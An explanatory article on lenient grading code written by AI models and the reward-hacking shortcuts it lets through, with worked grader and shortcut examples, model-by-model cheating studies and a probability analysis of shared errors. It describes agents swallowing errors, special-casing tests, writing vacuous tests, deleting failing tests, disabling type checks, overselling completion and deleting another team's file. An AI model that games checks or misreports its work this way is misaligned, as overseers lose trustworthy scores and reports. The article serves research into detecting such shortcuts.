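# Lenient grading code written by AI models, and the shortcuts it lets through

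## How grading code works and how a shortcut gets past it

A grader, which many papers call a verifier, is a program that inspects a finished piece of work and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. Developers of AI models use graders in benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the grader's verdicts add up to a model's score. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly, the grader's verdict serves as the reward, and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In both cases, the grader stands in for a person who would otherwise have to read the model's work.

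People once wrote almost all graders by hand. AI models now write them too, in one project for more than 800,000 programming tasks. The grader and the work it grades may therefore come from the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. If those models make the same mistake about what a finished task requires, the grader may not check the part that the graded model left out.

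A shortcut is a way to pass without doing what the task requires. Researchers call it reward hacking when training or scoring rewards the shortcut. A false acceptance occurs when a grader passes work that does not meet the task's requirements, and a false rejection occurs when it fails work that does. A lenient grader has a high rate of false acceptance, and it can also have a high rate of false rejection.

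### From a verdict to a score or a reward

A grader judges what an attempt left behind, which varies by task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this evidence for several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug reports from real Python projects, the grader receives the repaired code and runs tests inside it. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, it receives the final state of the file system. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it receives the messages and the state of the database before and after. The choice of evidence matters a good deal. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

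Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a format in which each agent task is a folder with an instruction, an environment, a test script and, optionally, a solution. The test script runs its checks and writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Often it needs only an exit code to determine the reward. An exit code is the whole number a program returns to the operating system when it stops. By convention, 0 means the program finished normally and any other number means it failed. According to Harbor, most Terminal-Bench tasks can get their reward from the exit code of pytest, a standard program for running Python tests. The tests consist of assertions, which are statements that must hold at a given point, such as "the output has two rows". When an assertion is false, the program stops with a non-zero exit code.

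Harbor copies the test folder into the environment only when the tests are due to run, so the graded model cannot read it while working. Tests kept from the model this way are called hidden tests. The optional solution is a reference solution, meaning one known to be correct, and for software repairs it is often called a gold patch. Running it through the grader shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now withdrawing, describes much the same arrangement, with a Python function that takes the model's output and some reference data and returns a number. If that function crashes, the output scores 0, so a bug in the grader can cause a false rejection.

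A benchmark score is an average of the grader's pass-or-fail results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average pass rate over 89 tasks with 15 attempts at each. A false acceptance would raise that average as much as an honest pass, so the two can't be told apart from the score alone.

Training uses the verdict differently, since it compares attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, has the rule in a simple form:

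advantage of attempt *i* = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of one attempt and mean(*R*) is the average reward over the group. Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, two take a shortcut and four plainly fail. A sound grader passes only the two correct attempts, so the average is 0.25, and each correct attempt gets +0.75 while every other attempt gets −0.25. A lenient grader that also passes the shortcuts raises the average to 0.5. The correct attempts and the shortcuts then each get +0.5, so training reinforces both equally, and it reinforces the correct attempts less than it would with the sound grader. If the grader rejects all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

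Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build training tasks, at AI labs and at the startups that supply them, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees put robustness against reward hacking first more consistently than any other quality criterion.

### Four weak graders, a sound one and a strict one

Take a small task. The graded model has to write a script, `dedupe.py`, that reads a CSV file (a table in plain text, with commas between the columns) of contacts. The columns are `name` and `email`. The script must write a new file with the same columns and exactly one row for each email address, and addresses that differ only in letter case count as the same. Where several rows share an address, any one of them may stay, unchanged. The instruction includes an example, `example.csv`:

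```
name,email
Ana,ana@example.com
Ana,ANA@example.com
Ben,ben@example.com
```

A correct script leaves one row for Ana and one for Ben. All the graders below use two helper functions, one that runs the script and returns its exit code and one that reads a table:

```python
import csv, os, subprocess, sys

def run(src, dst):
    return subprocess.run([sys.executable, "dedupe.py", src, dst]).returncode

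def rows(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        return list(csv.DictReader(f))
```

The weakest plausible grader checks only the exit code:

```python
assert run("contacts.csv", "clean.csv") == 0
```

The shortcut that passes it is swallowing errors. Python returns a non-zero exit code when an error stops a program, so a script need only catch every error and carry on:

```python
import sys
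try:
    dedupe(sys.argv[1], sys.argv[2])
except Exception:
    pass
```

This passes even if nobody ever wrote the function `dedupe`, because the resulting error disappears as well.

A slightly better grader checks that the output file exists and has the right format and columns, but not that its values are correct.

```python
run("contacts.csv", "clean.csv")
assert os.path.exists("clean.csv")
with open("clean.csv", newline="") as f:
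    assert next(csv.reader(f)) == ["name", "email"]
```

A script that writes the header line and stops will pass. It has thrown away the entire address book.

One might then reason that removing duplicates makes a table shorter, and test for that:

```python
run("contacts.csv", "clean.csv")
assert len(rows("clean.csv")) < len(rows("contacts.csv"))
```

A script can satisfy the assertion by deleting any row, such as the last contact, and leaving every duplicate in place. Adding the earlier checks does not help, because such a script also exits with 0 and writes both columns. The grader also fails a correct script when the file has no duplicates, because the script returns as many rows as it received.

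The fourth weak grader does compare values, but only on the example that the instruction has already shown to the graded model:

```python
run("example.csv", "clean.csv")
emails = sorted(r["email"].lower() for r in rows("clean.csv"))
assert emails == ["ana@example.com", "ben@example.com"]
```

Here the matching shortcut is special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers instead of computing them:

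```python
import sys
text = open(sys.argv[1]).read()
if "ana@example.com" in text:
    text = "name,email\nAna,ana@example.com\nBen,ben@example.com\n"
open(sys.argv[2], "w").write(text)
```

On any other address book the script copies the file unchanged, duplicates included.

A sound grader needs a hidden input and assertions that together amount to the task's requirements. Let `hidden.csv` hold a few hundred contacts, with some addresses in three different spellings, some that occur only once, and a name or two with a comma inside:

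```python
src = rows("hidden.csv")
assert run("hidden.csv", "out.csv") == 0
out = rows("out.csv")
keys = [r["email"].lower() for r in out]
assert len(keys) == len(set(keys))                     # no address twice
assert set(keys) == {r["email"].lower() for r in src}  # none lost, none invented
assert all(r in src for r in out)                      # rows unchanged
```

All four shortcuts fail here. The grader has to read `hidden.csv` before it runs the script. Otherwise, a script could empty the input file, write an empty output and pass every assertion, because two empty sets are equal. Even a grader with sound logic can give wrong results if the work it grades can interfere with it. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no task and still scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent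 or its code could modify, and accepted whatever results came out.

One more line makes the sound grader too strict:

```python
assert keys == sorted(keys)
```

The task did not require alphabetical order, so a script that keeps the contacts in their original order is correct, but this grader fails it. Such a line can get in when whoever wrote the grader tests it only against a reference solution that happens to sort, and sees a pass. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents a real case. The model GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader for a banking task with a list of permitted operations, but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The model's own trial solution also left out the query, so the trial did not reveal the mistake, and the grader then rejected all nine correct solutions that the researchers had prepared. When a grader and the solution used to test it share an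 assumption, the test can miss excessive strictness as well as leniency.

Human authors make the same mistake. Anthropic mentions tests that required a script at a file path the instruction never gave, and a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The second example is from CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic repaired the grading and several unclear tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive framework. Anthropic advises grading the result, not the steps that led to it.

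### Why models now write the graders

The simplest reason is that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, tasks collected from real use seldom come with a grader and cannot enter a training loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a training task, including its grader, costs roughly $200 to $2,000. At $200 each, 800,000 tasks would cost $160 million.

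*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built 807,693 programming tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose. For each task, a model writes a grading script whose exit code alone determines whether a solution passes. The pipeline keeps the script only if it fails on the code before the human developer's repair and passes on the code after it. Many of these scripts run tests that the developer supplied, but where those are hard to run, the model writes its own.

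The before-and-after check has a hole, and the models found it. Some of their scripts never ran the code at all. They used `grep`, a tool for searching text, to look for the words that the repair had added. The equivalent for the contacts task would be:

```bash
grep -q "lower()" dedupe.py
```

A script that contains only the comment `# lower()` passes, because the grader just searches for a word. The model that wrote the grader also took a shortcut, since its task was to tell two versions of the code apart and searching for a word is the easiest way to do that. In a trial on 320 pull requests, the share that received such a sham grader ranged from about 3% with Gemini 3 Pro to 10% with Claude Sonnet 4. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the same team, likewise mentions agents that "exploit superficial verification shortcuts" when they build environments. To address this,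 Chen and colleagues use a detector that reads each grader and sends sham ones back. In full production, though, one Qwen model both wrote the graders and served as the detector, and the team later applied the method to another Qwen model.

Other pipelines leave more to the model. In the one that produced 4,417 tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent proposes a task, a solution and a Python function that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent changes one or the other until the solution passes. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has one model rewrite the instruction, the reference solution and the tests jointly, and keeps a task only if the rewritten solution passes the rewritten tests. For each task in *Agent World Model* (2026), a model writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's work.

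A good argument for working this way is that checking is often much easier than solving. In DeepSeek's example, finding a three-day travel plan that meets a dozen constraints on hotels, restaurants and spending takes a long search, but checking one takes a few comparisons. However, requiring the solution and grader to agree only rules out a grader that rejects everything, and doesn't show what else the grader would accept. All four of the weak contacts graders meet this requirement, because a correct `dedupe.py` exits with 0, writes the right columns, shortens a file that has duplicates and gets the example right. An agent that is free to edit the check may also reach agreement by loosening it. DeepSeek further kept only tasks where at least one of 100 attempts passed, but this doesn't help, since a shortcut that passes will keep a task in.

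Models have also begun to work on the code that evaluates them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used the model extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic said there was a risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the system meant to measure it. The company judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent aims of that kind, and it had found no evidence of them in this one. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

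Both reasons concern deliberate interference. Only the passage's closing warning touches on a model that loosens a check in good faith because the looser version seems adequate. The disclosure is evidence of a practice but not of its effect, since Anthropic did not report that any score had changed. Repairing evaluation infrastructure is also broader work than writing graders.

### Three questions to keep apart

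Model-written graders pass some faulty work. But in Yin and colleagues' tests of 19 models, every model's graders were better at rejecting faulty work (79% to 96% of it) than at accepting correct work (21% to 70%). Taken alone, those figures suggest that the graders are more often too strict than too lenient.

It is harder to say whether model-written graders are more lenient than human-written ones, because the human-written ones are also poor. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that survived the review, yet 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the benchmark's own software counted skipped tests as passes. The distinction between human-written and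 model-written graders is also becoming less clear, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wondered how to make sure that paid contractors are not just using language models. A high rate of false acceptance among model-written graders is therefore weak evidence that they are more lenient until someone runs human-written graders on the same work.

A model-written grader can be strict overall and still be especially lenient towards models from its own family. The shared-author effect is the extra false acceptance that occurs when the grader and the graded model come from the same family, beyond the grader's general leniency and the model's general rate of shortcuts. Suppose that graders from family A pass 15% of A's faulty scripts and 10% of B's. The gap could come from favouritism, or A's faults could be harder to catch. Comparing these results with those of graders from family B helps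 separate the two explanations. If B's graders pass 12% of A's faulty scripts and 7% of B's, the gap is five points under both families of grader, so A's faults are harder to catch. If B's graders instead pass 7% of each, A's faults are no harder to catch in general, and the extra five points come from the pairing of author and graded model.

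## Which shortcuts models take, and whether families differ

A shared-author effect, in which a grader misses the shortcuts that its author's model family tends to take, depends on families having different habits. If every model took the same shortcuts equally often, a grader written by a Claude model would have no special blind spot for the work of other Claude models. A difference only in how often families cheat would not amount to a shared-author effect either. The idea gains most support if families take different kinds of shortcuts, for example if one tends to hard-code the expected answers while another tends to write tests that check nothing.

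### Overall rates

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

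| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the seven lowest rates. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fall between 16.6% and 44.1%.

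The spread within a family can be almost as wide as the spread across the whole table. Google's models run from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. OpenAI's good results also seem to be recent. The news site Forkast reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. METR used its own agent software and definition of cheating, so the two results are compatible. Still, they suggest that a cheating rate depends on the release and the test at least as much as on the family.

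Swapping one scenario for another could reorder the top of the table. Assuming that all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never elsewhere scores 4%. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore each have got nearly all of their 4.1% from a single scenario, possibly a different one for each. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon lie just outside opposite ends of that interval, and they are uncertain too. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much less sensitive to the choice of scenarios, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to reach 62.8%.

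The scenarios also reflect a broad idea of cheating. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether the same model would special-case a test or write a grader that misses special-casing.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. The rate at which models took such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, which covers four models in 24 scenarios, GPT-5-mini hacked consistently once a task became impossible, while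 Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on only four scenarios, found that results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three ways to detect shortcuts. It gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. It then looked for shortcuts using hidden tests, a language model as judge and a detector for edited test files, and checked all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Several later studies rely on such a judge, including the one most directly relevant to graders.

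### Tests that check nothing

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) has coding agents extend Scorch, an open-source framework for computing with tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers). In 194 of the 199 tasks, the agent must add a new feature and write tests for it. A run passes if the project's existing tests and the agent's new ones all succeed. The existing tests are thorough, but they mostly check that old features still work. The benchmark has no hidden tests for the new feature, so the agent writes part of its own grader.

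Under that rule, a vacuous test (one that passes whether or not the code is correct) is both a shortcut and a lenient grader. For the contacts task in the previous section, a vacuous test might run `dedupe.py` without opening the output.

Yan and Kjolstad audited all 1,393 runs, both passing and failing, with 199 from each of seven agents. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read the code changes and added tests and looked for four patterns. The table gives the share of judged runs in which each pattern occurred at least once.

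| Model | Runs judged | Vacuous test | Test misses the requested function | Weakened an existing test | No real code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 7.0% | 13.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 199 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 17.9% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
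| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 25.5% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |

These profiles do seem to show different kinds of faults. Opus 4.7's most common fault was writing a test that never exercised the function the task asked for. Gemini's faults were almost all vacuous tests. Qwen also wrote vacuous tests, and it submitted patches that changed nothing of substance. The three OpenAI models wrote no vacuous tests across 583 judged runs.

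Some of this may come from how the audit worked. To keep the judges from ruling on their own runs, Yan and Kjolstad had GPT-5.5 alone judge Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 alone judge GPT-5.5. For the other five agents, both judges had to agree, and the rates exclude runs on which they disagreed, including 87 of Gemini's 199 runs and 61 of Opus 4.6's. One judge will usually flag more runs than two who must agree, so the jump from 1.4% for Opus 4.6 to 13.1% for Opus 4.7 may not reflect a change in the models. The judges also did not agree especially well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.367, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

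This objection can't account for all the vacuous tests from Gemini and Qwen. If none of the disputed runs contained any, the rates would fall to about 10% for Gemini and 18% for Qwen. Both would still be above Opus 4.7's rate and well above the highest rate the disputed OpenAI runs could produce.

A more serious problem is that Gemini and Qwen were also the weakest agents, passing 31.7% and 22.1% of the tasks, compared with 64.8% for Opus 4.7. Vacuous tests may therefore be common to weak programmers in general rather than specific to these families. The instructions also barred agents from running the test suite, so they had to write tests without running them. And each family ran in different agent software (Claude Code for Claude, Codex CLI for the OpenAI models), so a habit caused by the software could not be distinguished from one caused by the model.

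The figures also don't show that the agents meant to cheat. A single vacuous test among dozens of good ones was enough for a flag, and the judges were told not to speculate about intent. They gave an overall verdict of "adversarial" to only 5.4% of Gemini's judged runs and 17.0% of Qwen's. Much of the rest is probably poor testing. Intent matters less for graders, though, because a model that writes empty tests out of carelessness would presumably write them for another model's work too, and the resulting false acceptances would be the same. Each agent tested only its own code, so the audit doesn't show whether Qwen's tests are more lenient towards Qwen's code than towards anyone else's.

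### Two families with the same training

The research group EleutherAI avoided some of these difficulties by training two model families on the same shortcuts. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type comes with a flawed grader that the exploit gets past, and a secure grader provides a comparison. The group fine-tuned (further trained) models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13.

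After training, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Qwen's low rate fits the group's earlier trouble with reinforcement learning, in which smaller Qwen 3 models learned exploits very slowly unless the prompt told them to look.

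This is better evidence of a family difference than a table of rates, because the training and the problems were the same. But EleutherAI tested only two models from each family, and the smaller Qwen was too weak to be informative. The evidence is also about how readily a habit spreads from one type of exploit to others, not which type a family prefers.

In the reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the flawed grader's verdicts and the secure grader's. Many of the cases in that gap were honest solutions with bugs that thin tests had missed. A count of false acceptances therefore includes honest mistakes as well as shortcuts.

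### Real coding sessions

A model may behave differently if it recognises that an artificial scenario is a test. To avoid this, Selena Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A judge model looked for overselling, which means telling the user that the work is more complete or better verified than it is, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without permission.

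| Sessions | Overselling | of which severe | Monitor evasion | of which severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

(The severe cases are percentages of all sessions.)

Some of these cases resemble lenient grading, because the agent loosened a check that its work did not pass. One agent, asked to update a project's tests, deleted a test that kept failing and reported the conversion as complete. Another added a line to the top of the TypeScript files in two directories to switch off type checking, because fixing the errors would have taken longer.

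Transluce charted results by model only for Claude. Overselling ranged from 62.2% of sessions with Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold at almost the same rate, about 34%, but Opus 4.6 evaded monitoring in 16.0% of its sessions and Opus 4.5 in 6.0%. Transluce warns that such comparisons are unreliable because people use different models for different tasks, so the gap in evasion may not reflect a difference between the models themselves. Haiku's figure comes from only 37 sessions. One user accounts for 41 of the severe evasion cases, nearly half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break.

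Overselling was six times as common in the SWE-chat sessions as in those from Transluce's own work, and monitor evasion was about twenty times as common. Different models may explain part of that gap, but so may different users, projects and rules. Few of the differences between families are as large, so these other factors might explain them too.

The judge was itself a Claude model, Opus 5. Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every case the judge marked as severe. This check could remove false alarms but not recover cases the judge had missed. If models overlook their own family's habits, this design would undercount those habits.

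There is little evidence beyond personal impressions of how families compare in everyday use. Ryan Greenblatt, whose essay inspired the Transluce study, wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's models. Greenblatt added that this experience came from unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check.

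### Searching for a leaked answer

Agents that repair real software can sometimes find the official repair, for instance in later versions of the code that someone forgot to remove. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) compared how hard nine models look for it on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Each model attempted each task three times. All nine ran in the same agent software, which removes one of the problems with TensorBench. Gui removed the later history, cut off the network and gave the agents read-only access, so there was no answer to find. Gui then recorded attempts to find one, in three grades of severity: looking for later versions of the code, digging through the version-control system's raw storage, and searching the rest of the machine.

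Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no such attempts. The only one recorded was a look at installed packages during a task about a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. The other eight models, all from Chinese developers, varied a great deal. On the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks other than the build failure, both MiniMax models searched on eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on five, Kimi K3 on three and Kimi K2.7 Code on none. The two MiniMax models differed in how they searched, with M3.1 Flash going into the raw storage on six of those tasks and M2.7 on only one.

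Gui attributes the searching to training in environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the models' training. Gui also notes that people had reported the same behaviour in earlier Claude models, so if it was once characteristic of the Claude family, it no longer is. Gui left out the GPT and Qwen models because of technical limits in the setup and doubts about which Qwen versions the cloud services run.

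The counts depend on what each study classes as cheating. Gui treats listing every commit in a repository, including those on other branches, as normal practice. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, instructed their judge model to count the same command as cheating. A model that often lists the full history would therefore be counted as cheating for it in their study but not in Gui's.

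This type of shortcut probably has the least to do with lenient graders. A copied repair is usually correct, so any grader that inspects only the finished code should pass it, no matter which model wrote the grader.

### Differences in kind, or only in rate

Qwen and OpenAI models rank differently in different studies. In TensorBench, Qwen3-Coder wrote more vacuous tests than any other model, and the OpenAI models wrote none. In EleutherAI's experiment, the OpenAI model cheated more readily than the Qwen model. The studies tested different models and gave them different opportunities to cheat, but the reversal still suggests that Qwen models don't consistently cheat more than OpenAI models.

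Overall shortcut rates differ widely between particular models. The data show much less about families, because rates shift from one release to the next and a developer can apparently train a habit away. TensorBench offers the best evidence on differences in the kinds of shortcuts models take, but the pattern there is confounded with ability and agent software. Its most convincing family trait is the absence of vacuous tests across three successive OpenAI models. Which tasks the agents passed also hints at a family resemblance, with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 agreeing more than any other pair (kappa 0.43). That agreement concerns what models can do rather than how they cheat, though shared failures could matter just as much to a grader.

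If shortcut habits depend more on the release than on the family, the shared-author effect should be strongest when the same model writes the grader and does the work, and weaker when an older model grades a newer one from the same family. A fair test of these habits would run several releases from each family on the same tasks, in the same agent software, with opportunities to take every type of shortcut, and count each type separately. Gray Swan publishes its results by model and by environment, so part of that comparison may already be possible.

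## The probability argument for errors shared by grader and graded model

Even if model families have distinct habits, a grader will favour its own family only if it tends to miss the shortcuts that family takes. Engineers of safety-critical software met a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on only one input in a million. A grader depends on the same independence, because it is useful only if it still works when the graded model has gone wrong.

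### Programs written apart that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results in the process. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

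Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students' universities did not explain the pattern, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both.

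Some of these faults are easy to imagine making. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the faults. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs. One explanation they offered is that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults, so the faults that remain are mostly ones people have in common.

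Proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had cautioned in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs. It does seem to extend to coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the specification seems partly responsible in this case.

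Redundancy still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that voted. A second opinion is therefore still useful when errors are shared, though less so. Evidence of this kind is still scarce for AI-written code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that most studies measure whether the code is correct, not whether different programs fail on the same inputs.

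### From difficulty to covariance

Why would programs fail together if their authors never met? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a simple answer, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers, among all who might write the program, whose version would fail on input *x*. Now pick two programmers at random. On any given input their failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

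P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to the next. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. In every other case, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. If one coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition becomes more likely, and so does a tail on the other coin.

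Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work by different methods and may find different inputs difficult. With a separate difficulty function for each team, the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for team A also tend to be hard for team B. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, and then the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this work, warns against assuming any particular level of dependence, including independence, without measuring it.

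A grader is not a second version of the program it grades, but the same mathematics applies. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used it for fault-finding, where they multiplied the probability that a fault is present by the probability that a search for faults misses it. For graders, let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the graded model takes a shortcut on task *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the grader misses the shortcut if the model takes it. An accepted shortcut on task *x* then has probability *s*(*x*)*m*(*x*). Covariance is by definition the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so over all tasks

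rate of accepted shortcuts = E[*sm*] = E[*s*]E[*m*] + Cov(*s*, *m*)

The product E[*s*]E[*m*] is the prediction based only on how often the model takes shortcuts and how often the grader misses them. The covariance depends on whether the two happen on the same tasks.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of task, with these invented probabilities:

| | First kind of task | Second kind of task | Average |
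|---|---|---|---|
| Graded model takes a shortcut | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Same-family grader misses it | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Other family's grader misses it | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Accepted shortcuts make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% of all attempts with the same-family grader and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% with the other family's grader. The second kind of task adds nothing, because the model never takes a shortcut there. Multiplying the average shortcut rate by the average acceptance rate gives 2% for both graders, so the covariance is +1 percentage point for the same-family grader and −1 for the other. A benchmark that planted equal numbers of shortcuts in both kinds of task would give both graders the same score, even though the same-family grader accepts three times as many of this model's actual shortcuts.

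Popov and Strigini (2010) point out in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that when one program checks another, how much it catches depends on which program it is checking. Two programs can go wrong in different ways on the same input. On the same task, one model might swallow errors while another special-cases the example, and a grader might catch only one of these shortcuts. The formula still holds if *x* stands for a task together with one particular shortcut.

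### The experiment with four acceptance rates

A positive covariance is not enough to show a shared-author effect. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies even to programs written independently, so a grader from another model family should also tend to miss shortcuts on tasks that are hard for everyone. To show the effect, a study would have to find that the same-family grader misses more of these shortcuts than its general leniency would predict.

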